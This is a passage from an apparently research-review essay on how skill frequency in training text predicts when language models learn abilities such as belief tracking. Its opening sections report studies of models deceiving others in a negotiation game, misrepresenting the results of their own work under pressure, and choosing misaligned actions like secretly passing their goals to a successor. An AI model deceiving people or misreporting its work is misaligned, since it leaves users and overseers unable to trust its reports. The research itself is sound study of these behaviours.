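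Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, measured ability and propensity separately in four newer models. One model played a restaurant consultant and another played a tourist. The consultant earned a commission for sending the tourist to a restaurant the tourist wouldn't want. When Pham instructed the models to deceive, most succeeded nearly every time. Without the instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to deceive a trusting tourist in 85% of games under one set of conditions. GPT-4o seldom tried, but it almost always succeeded when it did.

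In the most recent study, *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine current models 1,532 work tasks, such as downloading a file that turns out not to exist and reporting the result. Each task had a neutral version and a version that added pressure, a reward, weak checking or conflicting demands. The facts and available tools were otherwise the same. The table shows how often the models misrepresented what had happened, first in the neutral version and then in the other.

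| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2%, 37% | 2%, 32% | 2%, 48% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6%, 55% | 5%, 40% | 3%, 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9%, 36% | 20%, 64% | 58%, 83% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5%, 27% | 2%, 11% | 33%, 94% |
| Average of all nine | 10%, 51% | 10%, 37% | 31%, 87% |

On long tasks, Grok 4.5 went from almost never misrepresenting its work to almost always doing so. The model and its skills were the same, so only its circumstances can explain the change. General capability also predicted deception poorly, since more capable models tended to deceive less when reporting on their use of tools and slightly more when coding.

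Adding inducements to deceive didn't always lead to more deception. When the researchers added them to tasks that already offered a reward, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% with one inducement to 19% with four. The model refused the task more often instead, perhaps because the attempt to manipulate it had become obvious.

Some of these misrepresentations may not be lies in the strict sense. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases, but both were judging behaviour. An agent can write "download complete" because reports usually end that way, without considering what the reader will believe. The large difference between the two versions is better evidence that the models responded to incentives, but it doesn't show that they tracked anyone's beliefs.

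### How text about AI changes a model's choices

A prompt can supply the goal, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that training text can also have a large effect on what a model chooses. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

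The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly pass on its own. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of them, with about 2,800 documents per scenario for each of the two models. The researchers used the remaining 1,503, which the documents didn't cover, to test whether the effect would carry over to other situations.

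The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what its developers or users would want. The figures after post-training are for a prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios | Covered, after post-training | Other, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
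| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| With 1% on misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| With 1% on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The effect of the documents about well-behaved AIs carried over to the other scenarios and largely persisted after post-training. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the rate rose from 9% to 13%, but the model trained on ordinary text was still at 35%. The effect also persisted after further training on code and multiple-choice questions.

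Training on documents about misbehaving AIs had no effect on the model's behaviour in scenarios the documents didn't cover. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The good examples had benefits, but they made little difference to broad personality traits such as extraversion. They also didn't stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when the researchers later trained it on a narrow set of harmful examples.

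### Why these results concern propensity

Every scenario spells out both actions, so the model only has to pick a letter, without inventing a lie, working out what its developers believe, or keeping up a story afterwards. A model that picks the misaligned action 51% of the time may be no better at deceiving anyone than one that picks it 9% of the time. The researchers say their measures reflect propensities rather than the ability to carry out the actions.

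General ability can't easily explain the differences either. After post-training, the model trained on ordinary text averaged 49% on seven standard capability tests, compared with 46% for the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs and 45% for the one trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs. But none of these tests measures lying, so the extra text might have changed that ability without anyone noticing. Researchers could better test whether text frequency affects capability by adding stories that require the reader to follow a lie, then testing the models on tasks like Hagendorff's.

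The number of documents alone doesn't explain the size of the effects. The two sets of artificial documents were about the same size, but one raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 percentage points and the other lowered it by 36. The difference also appears in the odds of a misaligned choice, which rose by about a quarter in the first case and fell to about an eighth of their original value in the second.

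Frequency could reasonably explain the difference between the two sets. Ordinary web text already contains plenty about dangerous AI, so another 1% adds little, while detailed accounts of well-behaved AI are rare. But frequency can't explain the effects of timing. When the researchers added documents about misbehaving AIs only in roughly the last tenth of the base model's training, they used about a tenth as many tokens, yet misaligned choices rose to 67%. Adding the same amount at the very end raised them to 74%. The increases also appeared in scenarios that the documents didn't cover, and after post-training the rates were still higher than those of the model trained on ordinary text.

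The content of the training text also affected the rate of misaligned choices. About 880 million tokens of classic fiction, rewritten to include kind and loyal AI companions, reduced misaligned choices much less than about 500 million tokens of documents that described AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The documents may have worked better because they resembled the test scenarios, or because much of the text in the stories describes scenery and other characters.

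The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%. If the results hold up, a developer who counted documents about deceptive AI could get even the direction of the effect wrong. After post-training, a model trained on about 5.5 billion extra tokens about misbehaving AIs made misaligned choices 21% of the time in the covered scenarios, while one trained on only 500 million such tokens, but trained on them last, did so 43% of the time.

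## How the frequency of a skill in training text could be measured

The onset formula includes a use frequency, so a forecaster has to estimate how many tokens a skill would help to predict. In the earlier invented example, belief tracking helps on one token in 10 million. That would be about 30,000 of the roughly 300 billion tokens that the Pythia models were trained on, and nothing in the text marks them. Researchers have several ways to analyze collections of this size, but most of them count words, documents or topics. A forecaster would need to know how far such a count is likely to be from the number of tokens the skill helps to predict.

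### Word lists

The simplest method is to count the documents that contain words from a list. Tice and colleagues used such a list to remove most discussion of AI from training text, and models trained on the remaining text made fewer misaligned choices. The list targeted general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of base model training that adds higher-quality text.

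These figures measure how common a topic is, because the researchers wanted to remove that topic. They would greatly overestimate how often situational awareness is useful, since the list flags whole documents and very few of the words in them require self-knowledge. If a model needs 1,000 useful examples, as in the Roman numeral calculation, a use frequency of 9.30% would put the onset at only about 11,000 tokens, or a few dozen pages of text.

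A word list can also miss relevant text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an earlier study that looked for the training documents that most influenced particular model outputs. For one output, a top document was about a human struggling to survive in the desert. A list of AI terms would probably miss that document.

For belief tracking, words such as "thinks" and "believes" would flag opinion columns and product reviews but miss the detective novel described earlier.

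### Searching for phrases

Some tools index a whole collection of text so that researchers can look up how often any phrase occurs. One of them, infini-gram, can also use these counts to predict the next token. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) explains that infini-gram finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the collection, then calculates how often each token follows that run.

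*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool that searches 3.2 billion training documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for stretches of text that appear word for word in a model's answer. The results depend heavily on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens after their variables were renamed, because each new name broke up the matching stretch. Stories that require belief tracking differ from each other much more than that. One may involve wine and a garage and another a letter and a desk, with no phrase in common.

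Searching the training data works well for checking whether a model has seen a particular test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for their false belief passages in OLMo 2's training data. In the index of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, they found seven links to the archive that holds the passages, but the saved copies of those pages didn't include the passages. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, though the search doesn't measure how many other stories could have taught it the same skill.

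### Counting pairs of phrases

Counting phrases that occur together gets closer to what a task requires. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, took questions and their answers and paired phrases with related meanings, one from the question and one from the answer. For translation into Spanish, such a pair might be "good morning" and "buenos días". They then counted how often both phrases appeared in the same document in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. If $C$ stands for a count, $x$ for the question phrase and $y$ for the answer phrase, their estimate of how strongly one suggests the other is

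$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{C(x, y)}{C(x)}.$$

They compared these estimates with the probabilities that the Pythia models gave to the same answer phrases. On trivia questions, the rank correlation was above 0.35 in the best case and tended to be higher in larger models. On translation and school maths problems, they found no significant correlation. The counts are therefore of some use for predicting which facts a model can recall, but of very little use for predicting how it will translate a sentence or solve a problem.

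More encouragingly for forecasters, they found that in models with more than about 410 million parameters, performance on all four kinds of task tested generally improved with the number of relevant pairs in the training text, although the trend was noisy for maths and general knowledge. More relevant text may help a model even when it doesn't reproduce the patterns in that text. However, they compared performance across questions put to finished models, so the result doesn't show that the counts predict when a model learns a skill.

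For belief tracking, it isn't clear which pairs to count. In one version of the wine story David sees the move, and in the other he doesn't, but both mention the same wine, garage and fridge. A count of pairs would be almost the same for both, though the right answers are different.

### Labelling text by the skill it needs

Researchers can give a language model a definition of a skill and a sample of the training text, and have it flag each passage that a reader would need the skill to predict. The share of passages flagged estimates the skill's frequency.

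Researchers already use language models to label text by topic. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), GPT-4o-mini classified 3,000 examples from an OLMo model's post-training data. It labelled 4.84% of the examples in one dataset and 7.74% in another as maths. Yet the OLMo model solved only 8.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A sizeable share of text on a topic therefore doesn't guarantee the matching skill, though the comparison doesn't show why OLMo did badly, since the two models differ in many other ways.

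A forecaster could instead ask the classifier whether predicting any word in the passage requires keeping track of a character's false belief. But even a good classifier can give a misleading count when the skill is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 documents in a million require belief tracking. A classifier that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 true cases and 9,999 false ones, or about 10,090 documents in total. The forecaster would overestimate the frequency about a hundredfold and predict an onset about a hundred times too early.

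The error is much smaller for common skills, so it doesn't cancel out when a forecaster compares two skills:

| True cases in a million documents | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 99,000 |

A skill with 10,000 true cases is a hundred times as common as one with 100, but it gets less than twice as many flags. For the same reason, fitting the threshold $\tau$ on common skills won't correct the forecast for a rare one.

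If the forecaster knows the classifier's error rates, there is a standard correction. With $f$ as the share of documents flagged, $d$ as the detection rate and $e$ as the false alarm rate, the true share is

$$p = \frac{f - e}{d - e}.$$

In the example, this gives exactly 100 cases in a million. But if the forecaster believes the false alarm rate is 0.99% when it is really 1%, the estimate rises to 212 cases. If they believe it is 1.01%, the estimate falls below zero.

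Having people check a sample of the flagged documents would give a better estimate. Among 1,000 flags, they should find about nine true cases. That implies about 90 among all the flags, and dividing by the detection rate gives 100. Chance could easily move this estimate by a third in either direction, but that is far smaller than a hundredfold error. To estimate the detection rate, the forecaster could hide some known cases among the documents and see how many the classifier finds. The base-rate problem is therefore manageable if people can agree on which passages require the skill.

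The result is still a share of documents, but the onset formula requires a share of tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens and belief tracking helps on three tokens in each of the 100 true cases, the use frequency is three in 10 million. The share of documents, one in 10,000, is more than 300 times higher. The classifier would therefore have to mark individual words. For a composite ability, it should also identify passages that require all the components at once.

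### Clustering predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to find quanta without naming them in advance. Their method uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, the two gradients should point in similar directions. The method has four steps:

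1. Take a sample of tokens with their preceding text, and calculate the gradient of the model's loss on each token.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of gradients, $g_i$ and $g_j$, as $1 - \arccos(g_i \cdot g_j)/\pi$. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions.
4. Use spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing items into groups based on their similarities, to sort the tokens into a chosen number of clusters.

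They applied this to 10,000 tokens and the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They sorted the tokens into 400 clusters, many of which made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, though the numbers differed. Most of the others consisted of a single repeated token, usually predicted for a similar reason each time.

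The size of a cluster is a rough estimate of how often the model uses the corresponding quantum. If use frequencies follow the power law in the quantization model, cluster sizes should too. The researchers expected a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank, based on how loss falls with model size. They measured −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but also with many other slopes. Some of the curves also weren't clean power laws.

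This method comes closer than the others to measuring use frequency because it groups individual predictions by how the model makes them. But the slope describes the whole list of quanta and doesn't give the frequency of any particular skill. If the slope was wrong by 0.2, extrapolating to a skill 10,000 times further down the list would give a frequency about six times too high or too low.

Rare skills would also be missing from the sample. If belief tracking helps on one token in 10 million, a sample of 10,000 tokens will almost certainly contain no example of it. Collecting about 100 examples would require a billion tokens, and the table of similarities would then have a billion billion entries. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. It also assumes that each token depends on one quantum, although their results suggest that most depend on several.

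The clustering included only tokens that the model already predicted well, with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the right token a probability above 90%. A skill that the model lacks can't form a cluster in such a sample. Even a model that can track beliefs might rarely be that sure of the next word in a story, so the sample could miss that skill too.

A newer method uses the whole course of training. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to turn numerals into words, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". They measured how much each stretch of training helped with individual predictions and grouped the predictions that improved together. This produced 13 candidate quanta. In a finer breakdown into 22, those learned later tended to be useful less often, as the frequency view predicts. But number names follow a short list of known rules, and the method can find a quantum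 only after a network has learned it.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would have changed if a particular document had counted for slightly more in training. An exact calculation would mean retraining the model for every document. The usual approximation is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, $f$ measures how probable the model finds the answer, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. A document gets a high score if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

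*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for factual questions and 7.4% of the time for mathematical ones. The figures for the larger model were 30% and zero.

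The documents that influenced the models' answers to mathematical questions tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, pages explaining the calculation in code or formulas were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. This supports the frequency view's assumption that examples from many different texts can contribute to one skill.

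Reasonable evidence suggests that influence scores identify text that affects performance. When the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. But the scores rank documents rather than measure how often a skill appears. They decline gradually, so the number of documents that "teach" a skill depends on the chosen cutoff. Ranking all of a model's pretraining text for one question would also take about as much computation as pretraining itself. The researchers acknowledge that their sample could have missed rare documents that matter more than any they found.

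Wang and colleagues measured influence more simply, by comparing the gradient from a training document with the gradient from a test question at several checkpoints. Documents with both phrases of a pair had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. This suggests that phrase pairs identify useful text, though the researchers checked only 50 documents per question, and the difference was smallest for translation.

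There seems to be no similar study of false beliefs. The nearest work on social reasoning is *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which used OLMoTrace to look for the sources of OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining data. This figure is hard to interpret, because pretraining data makes up nearly all the text the tool searches, and a matching phrase needn't have influenced the answer.

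To study belief tracking, researchers could start with the 12 stories in the false belief test and look for documents that influence the answers to all 12 but have little effect on control questions about the same objects. The results would show what kind of natural text teaches the skill, but not how frequent it is. Researchers could then use a classifier to look for more text of that kind.

### Whether measuring a skill requires a model that has it

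A forecaster could measure a skill's use frequency directly by comparing the losses of two models that differ only in whether they have the skill. But this requires a model that already has the skill, so it can't help forecast when such a model will first exist.

Gradient clustering and influence functions start from predictions that a model can already make, so they can't measure the frequency of skills the model lacks. Comparing a small model with a large one has a similar limit, because it can't detect skills that both models lack. It also doesn't isolate a single skill, since the difference between the models reflects everything the large one has learned. Word lists and phrase searches don't need a skilled model, but they count words and phrases rather than uses of the skill.

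A stronger model could label the text, and the forecaster could use the labels to predict when a weaker model will learn the skill. People could also label text for belief tracking, because they already have the ability. Ruis and colleagues provide some evidence that models can help with this kind of work. They asked Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters, to search the influential documents for answers to their questions. It found every answer they had identified by hand and some they had missed. Judging whether a passage requires belief tracking is harder, but the method is promising.

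The labels would still not be enough, because in some labelled passages the weak model will already get the right word through a shortcut.

To estimate the benefit in the detective novel, a forecaster could rewrite the scene so that the inspector sees the butler move the letter from the desk. If the strong model's probability for "desk" drops sharply, its prediction depends on what the inspector knows. The forecaster could then compare the two models' probabilities for "desk" in the original passage. If the strong model gives it 0.8 and the weak model 0.2, for example, the benefit is up to two bits, since some of the gap may come from the strong model's other abilities. This estimate is still much closer to use frequency than a count of passages about beliefs would be.

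This reply works well enough for testing the theory and forecasting what smaller models will be able to do. It doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the most capable model will gain an ability that no earlier model had. People can still label the text if they have the ability themselves. However, they might find almost nothing in ordinary web text to label as situational awareness, and a model could still acquire that ability in other ways.

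### How to test a forecast

A forecaster could first test the recipe on skills that are easy to count, such as continuing Roman numerals or closing nested brackets. The forecaster would estimate the use frequency of perhaps 20 such skills in an open model's training text and find each skill's onset in the model's published checkpoints. Multiplying each skill's onset by its use frequency gives an estimate of $\tau$, the number of examples needed. If nearly all the estimates fell between 500 and 2,000, a forecast based on 1,000 would usually be right to within a factor of two. If they ranged from 100 to a million, frequency alone would be of little use.

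The researchers could then fit $\tau$ on half the skills and publish predictions for the other half before measuring their onsets. They should also compare the forecast with one based on difficulty alone. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows why. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for directions in OLMo 3 7B's internal activity that make it write like a certain kind of character. The direction for an evil character, one who harms or manipulates people, reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the direction for a humorous one had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain the order by how common and how simple each trait is. Both explanations are plausible, and telling them apart would require measuring frequency and simplicity separately.

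The strongest test would be to extend the earlier proposal of doubling the belief passages and train models on several controlled doses of text that requires belief tracking. This would also make it possible to measure how often ordinary text requires the skill. Let $p_0$ be this unknown frequency and $a$ the frequency that the researchers add. According to the onset formula,

$$D = \frac{\tau}{p_0 + a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{D} = \frac{p_0}{\tau} + \frac{a}{\tau}.$$

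Let $D$ be the number of tokens a model trains on before it learns a skill, and $p_0$ the frequency of tokens in ordinary text on which the skill is useful. A graph of $1/D$ against the frequency added by extra text should be a straight line, and dividing its intercept by its slope gives $p_0$. For example, suppose a model trained on ordinary text learns belief tracking after 10 billion tokens. If added stories make the skill useful on an extra one token in 10 million, and the model then learns it after 5 billion tokens, the skill must also be useful on about one token in 10 million in ordinary text. Chemists use a similar technique, standard addition, when other ingredients in a sample interfere with a measurement.

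This calculation doesn't require a classifier to search the ordinary text, but it assumes that a model learns as much from an added example as from a natural one. The added stories should therefore vary widely in plot and wording and shouldn't resemble the test. Each model should also be trained on the same total amount of fiction. Models given fewer of these stories would get more stories in which every character sees everything, so that all models get equal practice at following objects and people.

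The points might not form a straight line. If raising an already high dose no longer made the skill appear earlier, that would suggest that the model has to learn a prerequisite first. If small doses had no effect however long training continued, the threshold would seem to depend on the concentration of examples rather than their number.

The experiment would take a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues report that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. Five doses with three runs each would take around 300,000 hours at that size. A much smaller model would need less compute but might never pass the test, since OLMo 2 1B stayed at chance even after 4 trillion tokens.

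### Experiments that come close

A good way to check whether a count matters is to change the statistics of the training text and retrain the model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning in Olmo 3 7B's midtraining data. The researchers edited 10 billion tokens of this data so that "Okay" introduced short questions instead, and the retrained model's predictions changed accordingly. However, it is much harder to count how often a skill is useful than how often a word opens a passage.

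*Social Priors* (2026) reports that models came to expect worse of people when documents about people treating one another badly made up 1% of their training tokens. To check that gloomy text in general wasn't the cause, the researchers trained other models on accounts of good and bad luck that nobody caused. When asked to describe the user, these control models portrayed the person as manipulative in 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the model trained on bad behaviour. The experiment measured what models expect of people, and a model can expect manipulation without being better at working out what someone knows. A test of belief tracking would need equally careful controls.

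A composite ability may be learned best from a mixture of examples, some showing its parts and others showing the whole. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a small transformer to follow an object through a series of changes. Some examples showed single changes and others showed whole chains. Every change appeared singly, but the researchers kept some out of the training chains, then tested whether the model could use them in a chain. Models trained on a mixture did better than models trained on either kind alone, and the best mixture generally had a larger share of single changes when the chains were longer. A dose experiment that added only complete false belief stories might therefore underestimate how quickly a model could learn from a better mixture. Huang and colleagues fixed the amount of training and compared final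 accuracy, so their results don't show when the ability first appeared.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the proposed one. They trained models with 163 million parameters on a 1.1-billion-token mix of ordinary text and sentences that correctly state how two things compare, such as which of two countries is larger. The comparison sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the mix.

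At every dose, the models began by favouring whichever country the training text mentioned more often. With 0% or 0.01%, they then came to favour a country because of its position in the question, and never learned to compare. With 0.1%, the correct method began to appear after about 2,500 training steps. With 1%, it appeared within the first 1,000 steps, and the models did not first rely on position.

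The onset formula fits these results loosely. If onset is at 2,500 steps for a dose of 0.1%, it should be at 250 steps for 1% and 25,000 steps for 0.01%. The first prediction is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding of onset "within the first 1,000 steps", though that range is wide. The failure at 0.01% would also be consistent with the formula if training ended before step 25,000.

Chan and colleagues suggest instead that the failure occurs below a critical density, where learning the task reduces the loss too little to displace the shortcuts. This matters for forecasting because, if they are right, a model will never learn a skill below that density from more of the same text, whereas a model that only needed a certain number of examples would eventually learn even a rare skill, given enough text and capacity.

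Even with the same share of comparison sentences, the models learned to compare sooner when the researchers selected text so that every country appeared about equally often. They also found the same stages, in the same order, in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters that had received no added comparison sentences, though some stages were missing for some tasks and sizes. This makes it more plausible that we can learn something about large models from dose experiments on small ones.

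Comparing countries is much simpler than tracking beliefs, and the added sentences had the same form as the test questions. Training the 0.01% models for much longer would be a useful next step. If they learned the task after about ten times as many steps as the 0.1% models, that would support the onset formula. If they never learned it, a forecaster would need to know the critical density for belief tracking before estimating an onset.
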